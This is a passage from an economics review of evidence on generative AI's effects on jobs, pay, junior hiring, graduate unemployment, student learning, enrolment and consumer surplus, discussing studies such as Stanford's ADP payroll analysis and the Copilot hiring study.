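A company may adopt AI because business is good, in which case it would have hired more people anyway. To reduce this problem, Chandar and Klein Teeselink looked at companies' foreign subsidiaries. If a German company adopts AI, for example, its Brazilian subsidiary becomes more likely to use it too, for reasons unrelated to the Brazilian market. They could then compare such subsidiaries with similar ones whose parent companies hadn't adopted AI.

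At companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose by 6.7% and junior employment fell by 3% over five years, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). With those changes, a firm that started with 300 junior and 700 senior employees would have 291 juniors and 747 seniors. Its total employment would be 3.8% higher, and its junior share would fall from 30% to 28%.

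Chandar and Klein Teeselink attribute the lower junior share mainly to growth in senior jobs, and they describe the evidence for overall job growth as only suggestive. In their model, AI makes firms more productive, so they expand and need more workers of every kind, but it also takes over some tasks from particular groups of workers. The expansion seems to outweigh the lost tasks for senior workers but not for juniors.

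Job advertisements are an imperfect way to identify adopters. A company that advertises for AI skills is by definition hiring, while one that buys chatbot subscriptions but doesn't hire counts as a non-adopter. A thriving parent company might also expand all its subsidiaries, whether or not they use AI. The study covers multinationals, whereas the Danish declines were in small firms, so both results could be right.

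### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total and more than 16 times the October figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs jump 16-fold in November"). They blamed it for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, up 160% from the same period of 2025. Total cuts fell by 41%, according to the figures in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

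| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed on AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | about 1,116,000 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |

Companies have reasons to blame AI for too many of their job cuts. Investors will probably prefer to hear that a company is automating than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people. A company may also cut fewer jobs than it announced or start hiring again, as Klarna did. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast advise companies to state in their plans which work AI changes. An announcement that does so is easier to believe, because outsiders can check whether AI can do that work.

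A few announcements can also have a large effect on the count, as in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio had the most cuts of any state. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble (P&G) said the same month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If Challenger counted that plan under AI, it probably accounts for much of the jump. P&G's cuts will take years, and much of the automation in factories and warehouses may have little to do with generative AI.

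The reasons employers give for job cuts can also miss real effects of AI. Revell (2026) reports that AI was the most common reason given for three months in a row up to May 2026. By October, employers blamed it for only about 1,300 job cuts. AI's effect on work probably did not rise and fall that fast. Employers that fear bad publicity may give another reason, and those that leave vacancies unfilled announce no cuts.

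Even at face value, Challenger's numbers are small for an economy the size of America's. Fewer than 200,000 people a week were filing new unemployment claims in September (Berger 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*), and all the cuts employers blamed on AI in 11 months add up to less than one week of claims. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since Challenger began counting them in 2023. Even if all of those people were still unemployed, surveys comparing exposed and unexposed workers would probably not detect it, so Challenger's count is consistent with the lack of a rise in national unemployment.

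### Freelance writing and translation

Clients can replace freelancers without laying anyone off, so early losses of work are likely in freelance markets. Studies of online freelance platforms have found that AI is replacing people in writing and translation, while demand for some other skills is growing. Freelancers who lose clients rarely show up in the other data, because they usually can't claim unemployment insurance, no company announces their departure, and a translator with half the previous work still counts as employed.

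*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) examines the same substitution from the firms' side and estimates that it cuts costs by a factor of 20 to 25. Work that used to cost a firm $1,000 would then cost $40 to $50 in AI fees. The real saving is smaller if staff now spend time writing instructions and checking the results. The paper cautions that overall demand for labour could still grow even as particular firms replace labour with AI, for example if companies need more people to set up and maintain AI systems.

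### Pay in exposed occupations

AI could also hold down pay without eliminating jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It classifies an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index based on how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7% lower than in the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The shortfall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, but not significant for top earners. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by paying workers less.

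The 6.7% probably means that pay growth fell by 6.7 percentage points, as Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) describes it. Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a salary of roughly $72,000. If growth of 2% a year had instead slowed by 6.7%, it would still be 1.87%, and a worker on $72,000 would lose less than $100 a year.

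Measuring AI's effect on pay requires good wage data, but detailed American wages by occupation come mainly from a government survey that is poorly suited to tracking change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds each year's estimates from that May's responses and five earlier half-yearly rounds, then uses a model to bring the older wages up to date. The May 2024 figures therefore rely on responses going back to November 2021, and half of the six rounds date from November 2022 or earlier. California's employment department, which publishes the state's figures, says comparing periods is "not encouraged", partly because the survey's methods change (California EDD's *OEWS Wages*).

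Mixing old answers with new ones would usually make a sudden fall in pay look smaller, so it doesn't explain the result. Changes in method could explain it if they affected exposed occupations differently from others. The comparison group is a more likely problem, because pay for cooks, cleaners and other low-paid workers with little exposure to AI rose unusually fast after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff. Pay in exposed low-paid jobs could have fallen behind for that reason alone, which would also explain why the estimated effect is largest among the lowest-paid workers. It is hard to believe that AI alone caused a 24.3% shortfall in service workers' pay in about two years.

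Neither Danish study found any change in pay, which is another reason to doubt Edlich and Slok's result. American employers might behave differently, but the result needs confirmation from payroll or tax records that follow the same workers over time.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of businesses, buildings and other capital. In the third quarter of 2025, labour's share of US business income fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947.

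The labour share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, after adjusting for prices. Suppose a firm produces $1 million of value added and pays its staff $700,000, a labour share of 70%. If AI helps the same staff produce $1.1 million and their pay doesn't change, the share falls to 64%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

Most of the decline since 2000 happened before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed competition from imports, earlier kinds of automation and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. Those forces are still present, so a further fall after 2022 isn't evidence of a new cause.

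The measured gains from AI also look too small to explain much of the fall in labour's share. If that share is 56% and workers receive none of the gains, the 0.29% rise in output per worker that executives in four countries reported over three years would lower it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, the 1.8% gain that American finance executives reported for 2025 would lower it by about one point. But their firms' revenue per worker rose by only a third as much. Edlich and Slok estimate $28 billion in lost wages, which is less than 0.1% of US GDP.

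The investment boom could be lowering labour's share even without automation, because chip designers and cloud companies earn large profits with relatively few staff. If an economy with $1,000 of income and a labour share of 60% adds a chip company that earns $20 and pays $4 of it in wages, the share falls to 59.2%, even though everyone else's pay is unchanged. Separating this effect from automation would require comparing labour's share inside firms that use AI with its share in similar firms that don't.

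## Hiring of young workers

AI could be making first jobs harder to get without noticeably changing national employment totals, because people in their early twenties make up only a small part of the workforce. The best-known evidence for this comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) found that young people's employment had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. By the study's August 2026 revision, the gap had grown to 19%. Critics of the study mostly accept that young people are struggling to find work but disagree about the cause.

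### How the Stanford study arrives at 19%

ADP, the largest American payroll company, processes pay for firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so that clients joining or leaving ADP don't distort the figures. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, based on GPT-4's ratings of their tasks, and divide them into fifths. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

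The table sets employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Other three fifths | 100 | 110 |

Employment in the exposed occupations reached 89, which is 19% below the 110 it would have reached if it had kept pace with the other occupations (89/110 = 0.81).

The 19% gap isn't the share of these jobs that AI has eliminated, because about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a home health aide instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, but employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

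Employment of experienced workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, so the problem for young workers isn't that these occupations are shrinking as a whole.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026 young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th monthly decline in a row. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat.

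Young women have fared worse than young men, mainly because of the jobs they do. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, 44% of women and 32% of men work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and layoffs don't seem to have contributed. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the fall was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while hiring rates in the two groups moved apart. Pay has hardly reacted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, though their records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits also shows no obvious link with exposure.

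### Why AI might replace beginners first

The gap appears mainly where AI takes over tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure how often people hand an occupation's tasks to Claude (automation) and how often they work through them with it (complementary use). They compared occupations on both measures and total use together. Where automation was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for people over 40. Where complementary use was higher, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40, but there was no clear difference for the young.

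Usage records are an imperfect measure of what people do with AI. The age pattern is still informative, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young people most in the occupations where Claude's users delegate most to it.

One possible explanation is that new graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, such as tax rules or the grammar of a programming language. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as how to sense that a client is unhappy or that a plan will run late. Language models learn from text, so they may replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge.

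Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score depends mainly on the education a job requires, plus subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depends on required experience and on-the-job training, plus activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores. The result for tacit knowledge holds after accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, but the result for codified knowledge doesn't, so it may only show that young people are doing worse in graduate jobs.

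The theory also has to explain the trials in which beginners gained most from AI. The support assistant that helped new agents so much had learned what the best agents did from their chats with customers, so AI can pick up tacit knowledge too if a firm's records contain it. If AI makes beginners much better at their jobs, it isn't obvious why firms would want fewer of them.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) argue in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that AI takes over some junior tasks entirely and speeds up the rest, and that both effects reduce the number of juniors a firm needs for a given amount of work. A firm would need more juniors only if AI let them take over some of the work of senior staff, or if cheaper work brought in enough new business. In job advertisements from firms that adopted AI, they found that tasks AI can do became less common in junior roles after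 2023, with little sign that senior tasks had replaced them.

### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive because they can't show what would have happened without AI. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs. Their workers are more likely to have degrees and be able to work from home, and these jobs did unusually well during the pandemic. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

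To test the alternatives, the researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth while holding other characteristics constant. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| Characteristics held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
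|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Both estimates in the last row are imprecise enough to be consistent with no gap.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (2026), makes the case for interest rates as an explanation. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. In 238 million American job advertisements, vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the decline in young people's employment that the Stanford study found in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it implausible that firms reorganised around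 a chatbot in half a year, and the business version of ChatGPT didn't come out until August 2023.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a decline specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, then hires and lays off nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace the people who age out of them.

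Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. However, their measure of sensitivity is weak because it is based on interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies.

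They conceded part of the argument about timing. When they compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they wrote that other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier decline. These comparisons have since become less reliable, because the results changed noticeably when the researchers improved their data processing.

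*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that cover far more employers than ADP's. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI in each state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Interest rate changes may explain up to a quarter of this relative decline.

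Interest rates explain what has happened since less well, because the gap kept growing after they peaked and fell. Job advertisements have changed too. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel up to August 2025. But *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed in which entry-level advertisements fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 and senior ones rose by 14.7%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sources classify jobs differently and Indeed's figures cover all occupations.

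Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic explains little of the gap. The gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

The pandemic is a harder problem, because young people's employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a temporary boom explains only the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by November 2022. The other 17 took young people's relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

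That is a reasonable argument against a simple return to normal, but the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT arrived. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 and 17 points between then and June 2026, or about 5 points a year in both periods. AI may have taken over as the cause just as the reversal of the pandemic boom ended. Or a slower change that began before ChatGPT, such as the spread of remote work, may have continued throughout.

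### Education and remote work

Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates weakens the Stanford result most. It cuts the gap in half, and by more than two thirds in the sample that starts in 2021.

The smaller estimate, which holds education constant, is the better one if young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because they learned less during the pandemic. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, that estimate leaves out some of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

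Worse schooling for college students can't easily explain the pattern in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In those occupations, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and a similar difference is visible up to age 30. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, though, young people's employment has fallen overall, with much less difference between more and less exposed jobs. I think this is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the whole 19%.

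David Deming, the Harvard economist who helps run the Real-Time Population Survey, finds remote work a more convincing explanation than AI for the decline in junior hiring. He points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis that OPB describes found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. One plausible reason is that beginners are harder to train outside the office.

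The effects of AI and remote work are difficult to separate because jobs that are highly exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) summarises work by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakened once they took remote work into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

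The two causes may also reinforce each other. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, perhaps because they already relied on written messages and digital files.

### A weaker pattern in national surveys

The Stanford sample, drawn from ADP's clients, overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and people in exposed occupations, and it includes few firms with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024.

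| Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, ages 22 to 25 | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The national gap of 2.2 points is small enough to be due to chance. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains part of the disagreement. Without weights, the national gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

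The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which is good evidence that young people have lost ground in exposed office jobs in those industries. It is much less clear that the same has happened across the economy, because young people may have found exposed jobs at hospitals, schools and new small firms, which the payroll sample covers poorly or not at all.

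### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms to examine whether the firms cutting junior hiring are the ones using AI, which comparisons between occupations can't show. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Adopters made up only 3.7% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

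Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. As in the Stanford data, the decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer juniors, and juniors already employed there became less likely to leave.

Junior hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back because they expected AI to do junior workers' tasks soon. If those expectations were too optimistic, hiring may recover. But the early fall is also consistent with something else already reducing junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of juniors with seniors at the same firm rules out causes that affected both groups equally, but not a cause that hit juniors harder at the kind of firm that recruits AI specialists.

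Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come closest to an experiment. They studied 5,414 large firms that were already paying GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores and manages software code, when it launched its AI assistant Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Dillon works at Microsoft. Large firms are slow to buy software because lawyers and security staff are involved, so it is easier to add a product when a contract is already due for review. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so they are unlikely to be related to a firm's hiring plans.

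A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms not yet reviewed, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff each month. Since the review led only about a fifth of firms to adopt Copilot, the effect on those firms must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that their quarterly technical hiring fell by 29%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

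The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Hiring didn't change for experienced software engineers, or for systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code. Reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, or on technical hiring before Copilot existed, so a general budget cut at review time is unlikely to explain the fall.

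Raymond and Dillon also show why other studies disagree. Firms that later adopted Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021, so a simple comparison with firms that never adopted it would suggest that AI either cut hiring by 10% or raised the technical workforce by 7%, depending on the measure. Hiring also slowed sharply at firms that never bought Copilot. General conditions in technical occupations account for at least half of the fall since 2022.

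This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced junior hiring, but it covers only technical jobs at large firms. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents that write whole programs could have a larger effect.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Bouke Klein Teeselink's 2025 work on Britain among the studies that link AI to falling junior employment. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that employment of early-career workers also fell in Denmark, but that Humlum and Vestergaard found AI wasn't the reason.

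### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, more recent graduates should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu tested this with the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They compared those months with previous summers because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They found no significant rise, either in the rate itself or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added almost two points to the rate but didn't change the result.

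Unemployment among young people in general has risen. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that the rate for 20- to 24-year-olds rose from 5.5% in spring 2023, the lowest in 54 years, to 8.2% in December 2025. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment rose for young graduates and also for young people without degrees, who work in jobs less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause.

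Comparing graduates with people without degrees would miss a rise in unemployment that AI caused in both groups. This could happen if graduates who can't find office jobs take jobs in shops, leaving people without degrees unemployed. The comparison over time could also miss part of AI's effect, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four previous summers. If AI had been reducing graduate hiring gradually since 2023, the earlier figures would already include some of that effect.

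A drop in hiring can also take a long time to affect employment. At the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample, a 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer technical recruits a year in a technical workforce of 823. That shrinks the workforce by only about 2%, which is too little for their data to detect.

A cut in hiring affects young workers sooner. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, and each year it hires 250 new 22-year-olds to replace those who turn 26. If it cuts hiring by 10%, to 225, it will employ 975 young people after a year and 900 after four, without laying anyone off. Some of the 25 people who miss out each year take other jobs, go to graduate school or stop looking, so they don't count as unemployed. If only five keep searching, the unemployment rate among these young people rises by about half a percentage point, which a survey could easily miss.

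A graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of at an accounting firm still counts as employed, but may lose a lot in pay and promotions. New entrants also compete with people who have much more experience. *The Capability Transfer* reports, using Indeed's figures, that people with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs in May 2026, at 30%.

### Who trains the next experienced workers

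Junior staff do useful work while learning the skills they will need in senior roles. A junior lawyer who reads hundreds of contracts, for example, learns to spot the clauses that will cause trouble. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) considers what happens if people need to do work in order to learn to judge it. In that case, firms that hire fewer beginners wouldn't notice the resulting shortage of experienced staff until the people they didn't hire would have become experienced.

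Suppose an industry hires 1,000 beginners a year, and 400 of them are still there as senior staff ten years later. If it cuts hiring to 600 a year from 2025, it will gain 240 new senior staff a year from 2035 instead of 400. Hiring more beginners in 2035 wouldn't raise that number until 2045.

Individual firms have little reason to train beginners, because training is expensive and a trained employee can leave for a competitor. Each firm would rather hire experienced people whom others have trained, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. Firms that use AI may need such people more than before, to check its output. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that having fewer capable reviewers would make checking more expensive, even in fields where it works well today.

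There are early signs of this shift. After adopting Copilot, firms in Raymond and Dillon's study hired about as many experienced software engineers as before, but the new recruits had 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The firms still hire beginners for technical jobs, but Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cuts the share who go into jobs that consist largely of coding from 72% to 52%. Beginners are therefore more likely to start in areas such as security and infrastructure, where they can gain experience, although perhaps not the kind they need to review code well.

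Managers also seem to see limits to replacing beginners with AI. In an experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, their willingness to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level worker was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the task was complex. This reluctance protects some junior jobs, but beginners usually start with simple tasks, which managers are more willing to give to AI.

AI could also make training faster, as the assistant for customer support agents seems to have done. If AI teaches judgement as well as it speeds up routine work, an industry could produce the same number of senior staff from fewer beginners. The industry might also need fewer senior staff if AI learns to check its own work, which it still does badly on open-ended tasks. It is too early to test either possibility, because someone who couldn't get a first job at 22 in 2023 is only 25 now.

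## Effects on learning, consumers and public information

AI's effect on what people learn matters for the future supply of experienced workers, but it won't appear in output or job figures until today's students have careers. Those figures also leave out most of what people gain from free chatbots and the harm done when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, so researchers have had to measure all three effects in other ways.

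### Practising with AI, then working without it

Students can do better homework with a chatbot but learn less, because copying a correct answer isn't practice. Researchers therefore test students after taking the AI away. In a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 while they practised maths. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, and did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI.

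AI assistance can also leave adults worse at solving problems on their own. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid Americans to solve fraction problems online and gave a random group an assistant, GPT-5, that already had the solutions. After 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning. People who had lost it solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it, and skipped almost twice as many.

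Part of that gap arose because the researchers dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI users could avoid being dropped by copying answers. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. AI users who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, so they had less reason to persist than a student facing an exam.

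Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found learning gains with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025 they gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students answered 63.5% of questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later they were still 3.9 percentage points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often during the first test, which may explain about a fifth of their initial lead.

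Everyone in this trial spent about the same time studying. In ordinary coursework, many students use AI to finish sooner, and Contractor and Reyes caution that the effect on total learning then depends on how students use the saved time.

How students use AI seems to matter a lot. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their advantage was gone a week later. This group had only about six people, so the result is weak evidence on its own. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards hints, guided prompts or note-taking while others used the same AI tool more freely. In four of the six, the guided learners did better on later tests without AI.

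Using AI at work can also affect what people learn. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. In another study, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test.

### AI tutors in schools and universities

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier trials and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. A gain of 0.25 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

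| Learners | AI they could use | Later result without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school students | GPT-4 that gave answers | −0.19 |
| Turkish high school students | GPT-4 that gave only hints | −0.01 |
| American adults, second fractions experiment | GPT-5 that already had the solutions | −0.20 |
| Middlebury students, a week later | Ordinary ChatGPT | +0.21 |
| Sierra Leonean students | Guided tutor in maths lessons | +0.26 |

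The last row comes from Google's own trial, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. In about half of their maths lessons over eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms used a version of Gemini that asks guiding questions. Students worked in pairs, and teachers introduced the topic and led a discussion afterwards. The gain therefore reflects the whole lesson plan, including the tablets and computers, not just the AI. Students who were already good at maths gained more.

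Other tutoring trials look promising but have clear weaknesses. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students revising for their science GCSEs, the exams most British students take at 16, gained 0.33 standard deviations from an AI tutoring platform. But 31% of the students who took the first test missed the last one, and more of them were in the group without AI.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity in the online course system by 0.90. Students may have used the tutor instead of doing the reading and exercises that would have taught them more. The trial involved only 30 instructors, so differences between them could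 have affected the result.

The largest learning losses appear in a non-randomised study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students who chose their own AI tools. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished assignments 30% faster, but within six months their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. About 80% of AI users finished homework so fast and with such good marks that they were probably copying answers. Among users who spent as long on homework as other students, exam scores fell only slightly.

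These estimates assume that, without AI, users' exam scores would have changed in the same way as non-users' scores. That is doubtful, because a student who loses interest in school may both start copying homework and do worse in exams. Still, most trials are too short to detect a loss that builds up over months, and few researchers let students use AI as they please for that long.

Evidence from American schools is especially thin. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can support causal conclusions, up from 20 in its March review. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

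### Fewer computer science students

Enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so the undergraduate decline isn't part of a general fall in student numbers. Health programmes at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%.

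The graduate decline is harder to interpret. New full-time enrolment in science, engineering and health graduate programmes had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025 (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) points to costs and new limits on federal graduate loans, as well as uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

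The enrolment figures don't include students' reasons. Some students may fear that AI will write the code, while others may have heard about layoffs at technology companies or have friends who couldn't find a first job. Those layoffs and hiring difficulties could have causes other than AI. If fear of AI were the main reason, enrolment should also fall in other highly exposed fields, such as accounting. Even then, the decline would reflect students' expectations about programming jobs rather than actual changes in those jobs. Students who start a four-year degree now will graduate around 2030, when demand for programmers could be very different.

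### What free AI is worth to its users

GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it however useful it is. If a student asks a free chatbot for help with an essay instead of paying a tutor $50, and saves the money, GDP is $50 lower, even if the help was just as good. A $20 subscription adds $20, whether the customer would have paid $25 or $500 for it.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. To estimate it for AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share who refused each amount shows how many people value a month of AI at more than that.

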